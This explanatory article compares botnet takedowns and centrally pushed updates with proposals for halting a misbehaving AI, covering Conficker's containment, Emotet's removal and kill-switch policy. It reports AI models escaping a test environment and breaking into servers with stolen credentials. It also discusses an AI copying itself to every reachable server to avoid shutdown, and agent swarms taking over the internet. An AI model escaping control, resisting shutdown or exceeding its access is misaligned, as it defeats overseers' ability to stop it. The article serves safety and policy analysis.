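# Botnet takedowns and centrally pushed software updates as analogies for halting AI

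## Why botnets and software updates come up in arguments about switching off AI

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often meet the objection that an AI is a computer program, so someone can switch it off if it misbehaves. The usual reply is that a widely used AI runs in many places at once and has no single off switch. Both sides can cite older software that ran on very large numbers of machines. Some botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control without the owners' consent, outlasted every effort to remove them. Software updates support the objection instead, since a company can change its product on millions of customers' computers in a short time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

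### The objection and the reply

People were disputing the idea that a dangerous computer could simply be switched off before today's AI systems existed. In the 2016 blog post *the kill switch*, the writer recalls a colleague who thought computers would never be dangerous because people could always pull the plug. The writer answers that the computer might be running air traffic control, although backup systems and manual controls would reduce that risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar answer in a 2015 talk, reported in International Business Times' *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. He asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" and argued that a system is hard to switch off once people depend on it.

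In both answers, people could stop the machine but would suffer because they depend on it. The problem in more recent replies is that the software runs in too many places for anyone to stop it all. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay prompted by the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive in 2023, uses the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. To stop it, engineers would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several interfaces through which other companies' programs used the model, in data centers around the world. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services, so it would have had to take part too. Both companies probably also had unlisted experimental copies.

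Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026) argues that an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could copy itself to every server it had access to, and that stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published that September, makes a similar point: "There's no single plug to pull." The same article quotes President Donald Trump's objection that people will "always have something to stop them."

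These replies treat two quite different situations as one. Stopping GPT-4 would have been laborious, but two companies controlled the main services, and both could have cooperated. If an AI had copied itself onto strangers' machines, there would be no such list of owners to contact. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, made much the same distinction to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). He called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

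Even cutting the power to an AI is harder than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

### The basic terms

A botnet is a set of computers, called bots, that run the same malicious software and take orders from the same people without their owners' consent. Many bots are household devices. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer for general readers. Most of the devices were cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. A home camera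 in a botnet can keep filming the front door for its owner while it sends junk traffic to a website that the operators want to knock offline.

Operators usually direct their bots from a command server, a computer that sends out instructions and new code. The bots stay in contact with this server, so someone who took it over could send them false instructions or none at all.

An update channel is the route through which installed software accepts new code or settings from a party it was designed to trust. A phone uses one when it downloads a new version of its operating system overnight. CrowdStrike used one on July 19, 2024, to send what it called a Rapid Response Content update to its customers' Windows machines. Communications of the ACM lists canceled surgeries, grounded planes, and hours-long outages at emergency call centers among the results. A command server and an update channel do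 nearly the same technical job, since each lets a distant party change what a machine runs. The important difference is that the machine's owner agreed to the update channel.

Weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its maker or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The difference is like that between a streamed film, which the streaming service can withdraw from all its subscribers at once, and copies people have saved on their own disks, which the service cannot reach. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren defines switching off an AI as deleting its weights so that nobody can deploy it. This definition works much better for hosted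 models than for open-weight ones, because the maker cannot delete the copies people have downloaded.

### How people use the comparisons

The computer virus is probably the most familiar comparison. People who make it point out that the Morris worm of 1988, the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 and the Conficker worm kept spreading while people unplugged individual machines. They add that an AI model is also a file that people can copy to any number of places, so turning off one server would leave the other copies running. Some malware kept changing the addresses where it checked for instructions, and an AI might do something similar with ordinary email services.

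Critics of this comparison usually start with the difference in size. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes or less, while the weights of a large open-weight model take up hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them slow to move and hard to hide on a home computer. The examples are also open to question, because malware does not always survive attempts to remove it. In 2021, police used Emotet's own command servers to delete the botnet from its victims' machines.

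In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about a botnet as something AI would build and use, rather than as a comparison. In an essay calling for slower AI development, he warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, might use a botnet to take over the internet. Ortutay (2026) reports his estimate of the possible damage as billions of dollars in the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, while DoNews reports it as hundreds of billions.

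His main evidence was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents had done what they were trained to do and that the test environment's security was very lax. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that other experts doubted an AI takeover of the internet was feasible.

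The CrowdStrike failure comes up less often in these debates, and mostly as a warning. Ortutay mentions it alongside Amodei's essay as an example of how fragile the internet is. Some commentators on AI had already gone further in the days after the failure, arguing that a malicious update sent the same way could have wiped the machines permanently, and that an AI could cause such damage without a secret software flaw if people had already given it that level of access for convenience.

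Few writers seem to have drawn the opposite lesson, that a trusted party could use an update channel to halt software on millions of machines at once. Some come close, such as *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, a blog post from early 2026 about OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly among software developers. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, but at the time it relied on hosted models such as Claude and GPT-5, so the companies behind those models could have disabled a program that looked decentralized. The post adds that this holds only "for now", since users could connect the program to open-weight models instead.

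Other proposals would put the control in hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. Axios describes a related 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorization. Under both schemes, chips stop when permission lapses, so a stop order doesn't have to reach every copy of an AI. Each scheme would cover only the chips that contain the mechanism, and the think tank accepted that countries would have to coordinate to include it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

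### What makes such an analogy strong or weak

These comparisons are arguments from analogy, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives their general form. S and T are similar in certain known respects, and S has a further feature, Q, so T also has Q or some feature like it. In the virus argument, S is a worm such as Conficker and T is a widely deployed AI. The known similarity is that both exist as many copies on many machines, and Q is that nobody managed to remove all the copies. The premises give the conclusion some degree of support, and sometimes none, but they do not guarantee it.

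The shared features support Q only if they are relevant to it. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "same color as" among swans has the same logical structure as the relation "congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and Q. The encyclopedia considers that too strict as a general rule, partly because it would exclude analogies in mathematics. It is a sensible test for engineered systems, since people can usually find out why a piece of software survived or stopped.

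The number of copies alone does not establish whether software can be halted. Conficker and CrowdStrike's software both ran on millions of machines, but a single CrowdStrike update changed what its software did on every machine that received it. Anyone who argues only from the number of copies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI, depending on whether they compare it to Conficker or CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike could reach its copies and send them something they would accept, which the people fighting Conficker could not do. Anyone making an argument about AI has to show which of these positions someone trying to stop it would be in, and the answer may be different for a hosted model than for weights on a stranger's disk.

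Some malware has survived attempts to remove it, which is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI could survive too, but it is weak evidence that nobody could ever stop one.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Anyone trying to halt an AI first needs to know whether any channel reaches all the copies. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI, from monitoring it to disconnecting the electrical grid, and explain how each might fail. A shutdown by the developer fails if copies are already running on machines the developer does not control. Forced disconnection from the network may fail if the authorities miss even one path. Reaching 99% of the copies would be a good result for a buggy office program, but it may achieve very little against software that can spread again from the remaining 1%.

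A shutdown also depends on who can issue a command that the copies obey. Someone may be able to contact a machine but have no power to instruct the software on it. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a company's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented hardware. The license limits what the firm may build but gives the model's developer no way to switch the model off. The law is also unsettled. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Hall describes as still in committee in September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches haven't made clear who would use them, on what, and when.

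A command to halt software may delete it or only contain it, which means keeping it from receiving orders or doing harm while it stays installed. Software that is only contained can be switched back on, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016, 16 hours after its release, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages. About a week later, the company accidentally put it back online during a test. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes the same distinction in a plan for emergencies. Responders would first contain the AI, then eliminate it before lifting any restrictions, because otherwise they would face the same emergency again. A hostile system might meanwhile have left dormant copies on other devices.

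Finally, the command may break other things, which may take a long time to repair. TechInformed reported that after CrowdStrike issued its fix, many companies still had to repair their computers one by one. The most drastic measures against an AI would do far more damage. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of electrical power could directly affect life-support equipment, and recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies in advance, partly so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if necessary. Reluctance could also be a problem in much milder cases. Vermeer told Hall that a company would have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down a system carries operational costs and gives competitors an advantage.

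## Containment without removal: the Conficker worm

Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network without anyone opening a file. It appeared in November 2008 and built a botnet of several million Windows machines. Within about three months, a volunteer group of companies and researchers was cutting most of those machines off from the worm's author, but the group never managed to clean them. The containment deserves as much attention as the failed cleanup, because a botnet does far less harm when it can't receive orders.

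### How the worm spread

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in a Windows service that computers use to share files and printers. The flaw let an attacker run any code on a machine without a password by sending the service a specially written request. Microsoft released the patch outside its monthly schedule because code that exploited the flaw was already circulating. Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling a version for $37.80, according to *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, a report from SRI International (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009).

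The first version, Conficker A, came out about four weeks after the patch. An infected computer sent the malicious request to random machines. If a machine lacked the patch, the request made it connect back to the attacking computer and download a copy of the worm. The copy installed itself as a Windows service, so it ran again after every restart. It also intercepted later requests of the same kind, which could keep out rival malware that used the same route. It then began searching for other machines to infect.

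The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites measurements from SRI's monitoring network that show how fast the worm spread. For most of November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into the network, and older malware accounted for much of that activity. By nine the next morning, the figure had risen to 115,000 an hour.

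Any computer with the patch was safe from this attack, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Some organizations had turned off automatic patching to keep their systems stable. Many people with pirated copies of Windows rarely installed updates.

Version B, released on December 29, could also infect patched machines, because it spread on USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords such as "123456" on shared folders. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer sometimes reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in.

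On January 11, 2009, Microsoft used its Windows update channel to send out a tool that removed the early versions of the worm. The tool helped people who kept their machines up to date, but it did not reach those who had missed the original patch because they never installed updates. The worm also turned off Windows' automatic updates and blocked security software.

### How the bots looked for orders

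Older botnets usually had one or a few command servers at fixed addresses. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which calls Conficker "Downadup", describes the fixed address as the weakest link of such a botnet, since the operator can lose every bot when somebody shuts down or blocks that address. Conficker's author avoided this problem with domain generation, in which bots compute a new list of internet addresses each day to check for instructions.

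A bot got the date from a large public website such as Google or Yahoo, so a wrong clock on the infected computer made no difference. It used the date as the starting value for a formula whose results looked random but were the same for every bot that started from the same date. The bot turned these numbers into strings of letters and gave each string one of five endings: .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. This produced 250 addresses a day, and bots running version A tried the whole list every three hours. Version B used different constants in the formula, so its 250 addresses were different. It also added three endings, including China's .cn, and tried its list every two hours.

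The author could run the same formula in advance, register a single address from the next day's list and put new code there. Every bot that was online and could reach the address would find it. Once researchers had reverse-engineered the worm, they could run the formula too, and register the addresses before the author did. They pointed these addresses at sinkholes, servers that defenders run to receive the bots' connections in place of the operators' server. From each connection, they learned that an infected machine was checking for instructions, and roughly where it was.

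The defenders needed all 250 addresses for each of the two versions every day, while the worm's author needed only one.

### Why defenders could not give orders

Millions of bots requested new code from the defenders' sinkholes, but they ran only code that carried the worm author's digital signature. They would therefore have rejected a program sent by the defenders to delete the worm.

Porras and colleagues worked out the procedure. The author first computed a hash of the new program, a number, *M*, that comes out differently if anyone changes the program. He or she encrypted the program with *M* as the password and then computed a signature:

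*Sig* = *M*^*d* mod *N*

Here *d* is a secret number that only the author had, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*, a very large number. Every copy of the worm contained *N* and a second, public number, *e*. A bot that received a file reversed the calculation:

*M* = *Sig*^*e* mod *N*

The bot used *M* to decrypt the program, computed the hash of the result and compared it with *M*. It ran the program if the two matched and discarded the file if they didn't.

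Anyone could read *N* and *e* out of a captured copy of the worm, but finding *d* from them would have meant splitting *N* into its prime factors. *N* was 1,024 bits long in version A and about 4,096 bits in version B. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) judged that nobody could break even the shorter key in an acceptable time. It also considered faking an attack on a version B bot. When another infected computer attacked such a bot, the bot read the attack and downloaded any newer version of the worm it offered. A defender could have offered a cleaning program the same way, but the bot would have checked the signature on that file as well.

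Legitimate companies sign their updates for the same reason, to stop outsiders from sending code to their customers' machines. In Conficker's case, signing stopped the defenders, who controlled the domains where the bots looked for orders but could not issue any. Police later deleted Emotet, by contrast, through its own command servers.

The signature may not have blocked every way for outsiders to take control of the botnet. Leder and Werner had found exploitable flaws in Conficker, and left the details out of their public paper at the defenders' request. Several people also described to the Rendon Group how someone might hijack the botnet, though they saw this mainly as a danger from criminals or governments.

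### Blocking the addresses

Defenders had tried the same kind of blocking a few months earlier against Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of 2008. After authorities took down Srizbi's command servers at a hosting company called McColo, the security firm FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, registered the addresses that the bots would contact next. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to keep registering new addresses, and the operators regained control of the bots.

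The first attempt to block Conficker could easily have ended the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering about 500 addresses a day at its own expense. On January 28, 2009, one of the company's researchers asked for financial help from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names. ICANN staff met the following week in Atlanta with Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and several registries. A registry keeps the master list of addresses under one top-level domain, the ending of an address, such as .com.

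Three companies ran the registries for all five domain endings that version A used. They agreed to block the worm's addresses themselves, and ICANN waived its fees, so the defenders no longer had to buy each address. The defenders had worried about .cn, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly. By some accounts, those authorities also took over addresses that already had owners, without checking who they were.

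The defenders became known as the Conficker Working Group. By the time they announced themselves on February 12, they had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days.

The work was tedious. Members generated the lists, sent them to the registries and investigated any address that somebody already owned. Millions of bots were due to contact an address owned by Southwest Airlines on March 13, and the traffic might have slowed or crashed its website, so the airline pointed the address at one of the group's sinkholes. Most members had other full-time jobs and did much of the work at night and on weekends.

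### Version C

The author reacted within days. On February 16, researchers identified a modified version B that could receive new code without contacting any of the computed addresses. Version C, a major rewrite that Microsoft calls version D, followed within weeks. From April 1, bots running it would compute 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over about 110 top-level domains. Each bot would try 500 of these addresses, chosen at random.

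Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries, so the group had less than three weeks to win over more than 100 registries with different laws and languages. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), this seemed impossible at first. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order, and even a day's delay was serious because the list changed daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority eventually cooperated, and the Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked all of the addresses on April 1.

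By then the author had already moved nearly a million machines to version C. Unlike its predecessors, version C did not spread to new victims, so the author had to deliver it as an update to existing bots. Some machines had received it by March 5. More received it on March 10 and 17, after members of the group mistakenly left addresses unregistered. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed addresses as two in one place and three in another. On March 19, one member wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c."

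That was too pessimistic. As far as SRI's researchers knew in September 2009, the update reached some version B machines but no version A machines. Most version B machines did not receive it, even though each tried every address on its list and could in principle have found an open one. Many were probably switched off or unable to get through. Symantec points out that a server struggles to answer requests from three million machines at once.

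### The arithmetic of a missed address

Under version C, each bot tried 500 of 50,000 addresses, so the chance that it would try any particular one on a given day was 1%. The chance that it would miss that address was 99%. If the defenders left *k* addresses open and the author registered them all, the share of bots that found at least one of them was

1 − 0.99^*k*

This assumes that each bot chooses at random and independently of the others.

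| Addresses left open | Share of the 50,000 | Bots reached in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 26% |
| 69 | 0.14% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

Blocking 99% of the addresses would therefore have barely hindered an author who registered the other 500. To keep the author from reaching more than 5% of the bots, the group had to block at least 49,995 addresses every day.

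Small mistakes also add up over time if the bots choose a new set of addresses each day. One missed address a day for 30 days reaches about 26% of bots, the same share as 30 missed addresses on one day. Symantec estimated a third for the same case, which is roughly the total from adding 1% for each day, a method that counts some bots more than once.

The assumption of independent choice looks sound. Leder and Werner found that each running copy of the worm started its random selection from values such as how long the computer had been on, which differ between machines. The assumption that every bot completes its list is weaker. A bot paused for 40 to 50 seconds between attempts, so it needed five and a half to seven hours to get through 500 addresses. A computer that was on for only an hour a day would have tried about 80. Defenders could also get a malicious server shut down partway through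 the day. A missed address would therefore have reached fewer bots than the table suggests, at least among those that relied on the address list alone.

Missing a single address did less harm with version C than with the earlier versions, because only 1% of the bots using version C's list could reach it, whereas every version B bot could reach a missed address on its list. But the defenders now had 200 times as many addresses to block and far more organizations to persuade. Piscitello concludes that this kind of blocking does not scale, because the worm's author can lengthen the list much more easily than the registries can keep up with it.

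### Peer-to-peer updating

Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses were mainly meant to waste their time. Version C also had a peer-to-peer system, which let bots pass instructions to one another without a central server, and these members considered it the greater threat.

Later that year, SRI's Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reconstructed the code in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* and showed that the peer-to-peer protocol was simple. A bot searched the internet for other bots running version C. When two connected, they compared the version numbers of their latest files from the worm's author, and the one with the newer file sent it to the other. The receiving bot checked the author's signature before running the file. A file given to a few bots could spread to the rest, so even the 1% that found one open address could have supplied many others.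 By March 18, 2009, the internet measurement group CAIDA was seeing 14 million packets of this peer-to-peer traffic an hour.

The computed addresses had become a backup. A version C bot stopped trying them while it had a current file to share with its peers. Porras and colleagues wrote that defenders had no comparable way to block files sent between bots.

In early April, the author used the new route to send version C machines an update, known as version E. It installed one program that sent spam and another that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. Version E was set to delete itself on May 3, leaving version C in place. Some researchers took this as a sign that the author had rented out the botnet for a month.

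Defenders have since found ways to attack peer-to-peer botnets. In September 2026, US and European authorities disrupted Sality, which had been running for 23 years. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the authorities manipulated the bots' peer lists and took down the web addresses from which the bots fetched new code. According to *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026), this cut the infected machines off from the operator. This approach might have worked less well on Conficker, whose bots could search the entire internet for new peers.

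### How far the containment worked

The working group regards keeping the author from controlling the botnet as its greatest success. Version E is an obvious exception, since the author did deliver code to hundreds of thousands of machines and criminals profited from it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program, although Conficker can hardly have been the source of all those sales. The FBI and foreign police arrested several people connected with the scheme in 2011. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one called the effort a success or a qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. These members were judging their own work, and they also reviewed drafts of the Rendon Group's report.

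It is harder to say why nothing worse happened. The Rendon Group concedes that the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest." Several members of the Conficker Working Group thought a determined author would have found a mistake in the blocking and used it. Others suspected that the author had been scared off by the publicity or had never planned a large attack.

Conficker's author was certainly capable of more. Version B contained an encryption method published less than three months earlier, and each new version got around something the defenders had just done. But the updates stopped after version E. Version C machines could still receive files from one another, and the defenders could not prevent this, so blocking addresses cannot explain why those machines received nothing more. The author seems to have given up on them voluntarily, or at least for reasons unrelated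 to the address lists.

The evidence that blocking worked is much stronger for versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet. The worm's author was trying to update those machines in March 2009 and succeeded when the group made mistakes. Version A machines apparently never received an update. Blocking clearly hindered an active opponent for several weeks. The author then stopped, so it is unknown whether blocking could have held for years against someone who kept trying.

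### The machines that stayed infected

One member of the group called the cleanup an "absolute failure," and another said they had "barely even touched" it. Some thought they should have started on it earlier, while others thought it had always been impossible.

To contain Conficker, the group had to persuade about 110 registries, most of which had technical staff and a professional interest in the internet's security. But removing it meant cleaning several million computers, whose owners mostly didn't know they were infected because the worm used few resources and their machines seemed to work normally. Internet providers could have contacted these customers, but the group approached the providers haphazardly, through personal acquaintances. Once the botnet was quiet, some providers may have decided that dealing with it was no longer worth the trouble.

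The blocking had to continue for as long as the machines stayed infected, and the group had no plan for ending it. One member said that work involving the worm's encryption would have taken at least six months, and that nobody started it because they expected the whole effort to end sooner. Nearly all the country registries agreed to keep blocking until the end of 2009, but some then said they would stop blocking version C's addresses, citing the cost and doubts about whether their laws allowed it. The Srizbi case had already shown what could happen when blocking lapsed. Old infections can also become useful again much later. Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* describes a worm that was distributing new malware in November 2026, seven years after police seized its servers.

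Estimates of how many machines Conficker infected vary widely. In March 2009, SRI's researchers estimated that version A had fewer than one million active machines and version B fewer than three million. Late that year, a year after the worm appeared, the Rendon Group put versions A and B at between five and 13 million computers, connecting from about six million IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Sinkholes record IP addresses, which are a poor guide to the number of machines because several computers in an office may share one, while a home computer may get a new one every few days. Version C shrank faster than the others, from over a million IP addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December.

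The most careful later count comes from Asghari and colleagues, who had access to the group's sinkhole records up to September 2014. After correcting for changing IP addresses, they found that nearly a million machines were still infected almost six years after the worm appeared. In the median country, the number of bots fell by 37% a year, which leaves about a tenth of them after five years. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had national centers to help people clean infected machines, but the researchers found that these had made no visible difference to Conficker. They also found that some Conficker machines had been infected by a second botnet, GameoverZeus, so cutting the bots off from one operator had not made them safe from others.

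About a year later the internet data company DomainTools was still reporting more than 700,000 infected IP addresses. The newest published figure appears to be from around 2020, when *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* cited the antivirus company Bitdefender's count of up to 150,000 Conficker detections a month, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. That number can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, since one computer can produce many detections and Bitdefender's count covers only machines that run its software.

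## Removal by remote command: the Emotet takedown

In January 2021, police took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. Police used the servers to send those computers a file that immediately cut them off from the operators and deleted Emotet three months later. The Conficker Working Group had never been able to send Conficker's bots anything they would run. Emotet still returned before the end of 2021, with help from another botnet that had survived a takedown attempt.

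Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It usually arrived by email in a Word document that looked like an invoice, a shipping notice or information about COVID-19. If the recipient opened the document and enabled its macros, small programs stored inside it, one of them installed Emotet. As Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) explains, other gangs then paid to put their own malware on the machine. These included TrickBot, which stole bank details, and Ryuk, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom. A 2017 infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million.

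### Three layers of servers

An FBI agent's affidavit, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), describes three tiers of Emotet command servers. Tier 1 consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners apparently didn't know they had been hacked. The operators rented the servers in Tiers 2 and 3. Every copy of Emotet contained a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses, and about every 15 minutes it tried them in turn until one responded. That server passed the infected computer's encrypted message to Tier 2, which passed it to Tier 3. The operators sent out instructions and new software from control panels on Tier 3.

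Anyone who examined an infected computer would find only the Tier 1 addresses, and the operators could do without some of those. *Reverse engineering Emotet*, a study by GRNET CERT, the security team of Greece's research network, lists 126 command servers around the world, only a fraction of which were online at any one time. Emotet was actually three botnets, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine that interviewed two of the police officers involved. Each had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and a bot from one could not communicate with the others.

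The upper layers were much smaller. Emotet used several hundred servers in all, but the Dutch police counted only three primary ones.

### How the police got in

The Dutch police opened their investigation in July 2019, after US authorities warned them. They tapped the traffic of some of the servers and exchanged technical information with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet. According to slides by the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram, German investigators were lucky at the start to learn of a server in Brazil that distributed malware for Emotet and had publicly readable log files. They used the logs to find an important part of Emotet's infrastructure in Germany.

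By April 2020, the Dutch police knew the whole network well, but they could only listen in. Dutch law allowed them to hack into computers in serious criminal cases, but only on Dutch territory, and the three central servers were in Russia. In September 2020, the operators moved two of them to the Netherlands. The police hacked into them at night, when the operators were less active, in an operation that took dozens of experts. They could then watch the operators start new email campaigns and steal passwords.

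Ransomware usually came some time after an Emotet infection. In the meantime, the police could either keep watching to learn more about the gang, or warn the companies at risk and perhaps alert the operators. They decided to warn companies as early as possible, through discreet channels.

The Dutch police and their German colleagues built a new set of command servers and, on about January 26, 2021, locked the operators out of the old ones. Authorities in eight countries took part. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the Dutch police considered simultaneous action necessary to stop the operators from rebuilding. German prosecutors seized 17 servers. A public list of active Emotet command servers shrank from 98 to 20, and police may have been running some of those that remained. The police could not shut down every server, because the bots needed a working one from which to collect the police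 file.

The takedown might have gone very differently if Emotet's operators had left their servers in Russia, because the Dutch police would have needed help from the Russian authorities. Foreign governments often answer such requests slowly or not at all.

### The replacement file

The police replaced the current version of Emotet on the servers with a file of their own. Any bot that was switched on and reached one of these servers downloaded the file as an ordinary update. GRNET CERT observed this through a program it had written to imitate an Emotet bot and monitor what the servers sent out. Most of the files the program received were add-on modules, and the only new version of Emotet was the one from the police.

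Emotet's servers labeled each file with a type, and type 4 meant an update to Emotet itself. The bot saved the update and ran it, passing it the location and name of the copy already running so that the new version could replace the old one.

The police version changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers. The bot kept checking in, but only with the police servers, which recorded its IP address and passed nothing on, and the operators could not regain control of it. Newly infected computers could also connect to the police. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, opened one of the old malicious documents on a test machine, which then downloaded the police version and contacted a police server.

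The file also contained a deletion date, April 25. Analysts at first read it as March 25 because the code gave the month as 3, but the code counted months from zero. Until the deletion date, the file ran otherwise ordinary Emotet code.

At 1 p.m. on April 25, 2021, by each computer's clock, the file deleted the Windows service and the start-up entry that launched Emotet whenever the computer restarted. According to the Malwarebytes analysis quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, it also tried to move its program file to a temporary folder, failed, and quit. The program file presumably stayed on the disk with nothing left to start it.

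### Why the bots accepted the file

Emotet checked where its instructions came from. When a bot contacted a server, it generated a random session key and encrypted it with a public key built into every copy of Emotet, so only someone with the matching private key could read the message. The server signed its reply with that private key, and the bot verified the signature with the public key. Intel 471 (2021), a security company, also found that the old version of Emotet used its built-in key to validate messages. Someone who took over an address on a bot's list without the private key could not have read the bot's messages or sent it anything it would accept.

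The police could do both because they controlled the central servers. Emotet's servers had to answer each bot separately, using a session key the bot had just created, so they needed constant access to the private key. GRNET CERT found that all the servers shared the same key, and whoever controlled them could almost certainly use it. The published accounts don't explain how the police signed their file, but the FBI agent describes them as replacing one file with another on a server. The server's own software probably signed the new file, as it did everything else it sent.

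Emotet and Conficker differed more in where their operators kept the signing key than in whether they checked signatures. Conficker's author could sign a file once, on a private computer, and then put it on any server, so the key never had to be anywhere defenders could seize it.

Emotet's operators could have protected themselves better by signing each new version with a second key that they kept offline. The police could still have cut the bots off by taking over the servers, but replacing the software would have been much harder.

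Emotet's key was also fairly weak. It was 768 bits long, shorter than any of Conficker's, and researchers had factored a number of that length in 2009. With enough computing power, an outsider might have worked out the private key without entering a server.

### Why the deletion waited until April

The police probably could have stopped the bots on the first day. GRNET CERT found that a server's reply could include a termination flag, which made Emotet move its program file out of the way and quit. The police chose to keep Emotet running under their control for three months.

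The German federal police, who led this part of the operation, explained on January 27 that they needed to identify the affected computers so that they could collect evidence and the owners could clean their machines completely. Each time a bot contacted a police server, it revealed the infected computer's IP address. Those messages would stop once Emotet was removed, even if other malware remained on the machine. Hasherezade and Segura had guessed at a similar reason, that system administrators needed time to investigate and look for other infections.

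National response teams used the time to contact victims. In March, nic.at's *CERT.at provides support after Emotet takedown* (2021) reported that Austria's team had been helping with the cleanup since the January operation.

The delay seems reasonable, because Emotet could do little harm while it was contacting only police servers. But the delay meant the police had to keep those servers running and secure. Anyone who broke into them before April 25 might have gained control of tens of thousands of computers.

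### How many computers the police reached

Accounts of the takedown include two very different numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers worldwide appeared to have been infected at some time between April 1, 2020 and January 17, 2021. On April 16, 2021, the German federal police announced that they had redirected more than 50,000 systems to their own servers.

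The second number is about 3% of the first, but we can't use that percentage as the share of the botnet that the operation reached. The first number covers almost ten months, during which many owners must have cleaned or replaced their computers. It is also based on IP addresses, like the Conficker counts, so it may include some computers more than once. Calculating a success rate would require the number of computers infected on the day of the takedown, which nobody seems to have published.

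The police file seems to have spread slowly at first in the United States, where more than 45,000 computers appeared to be infected in January. By February 19, about 2,000 had received it, and the FBI was asking for its fourth warrant because thousands of others had not. A computer could not collect the file while it was switched off, and probably could not if its list no longer contained a working server.

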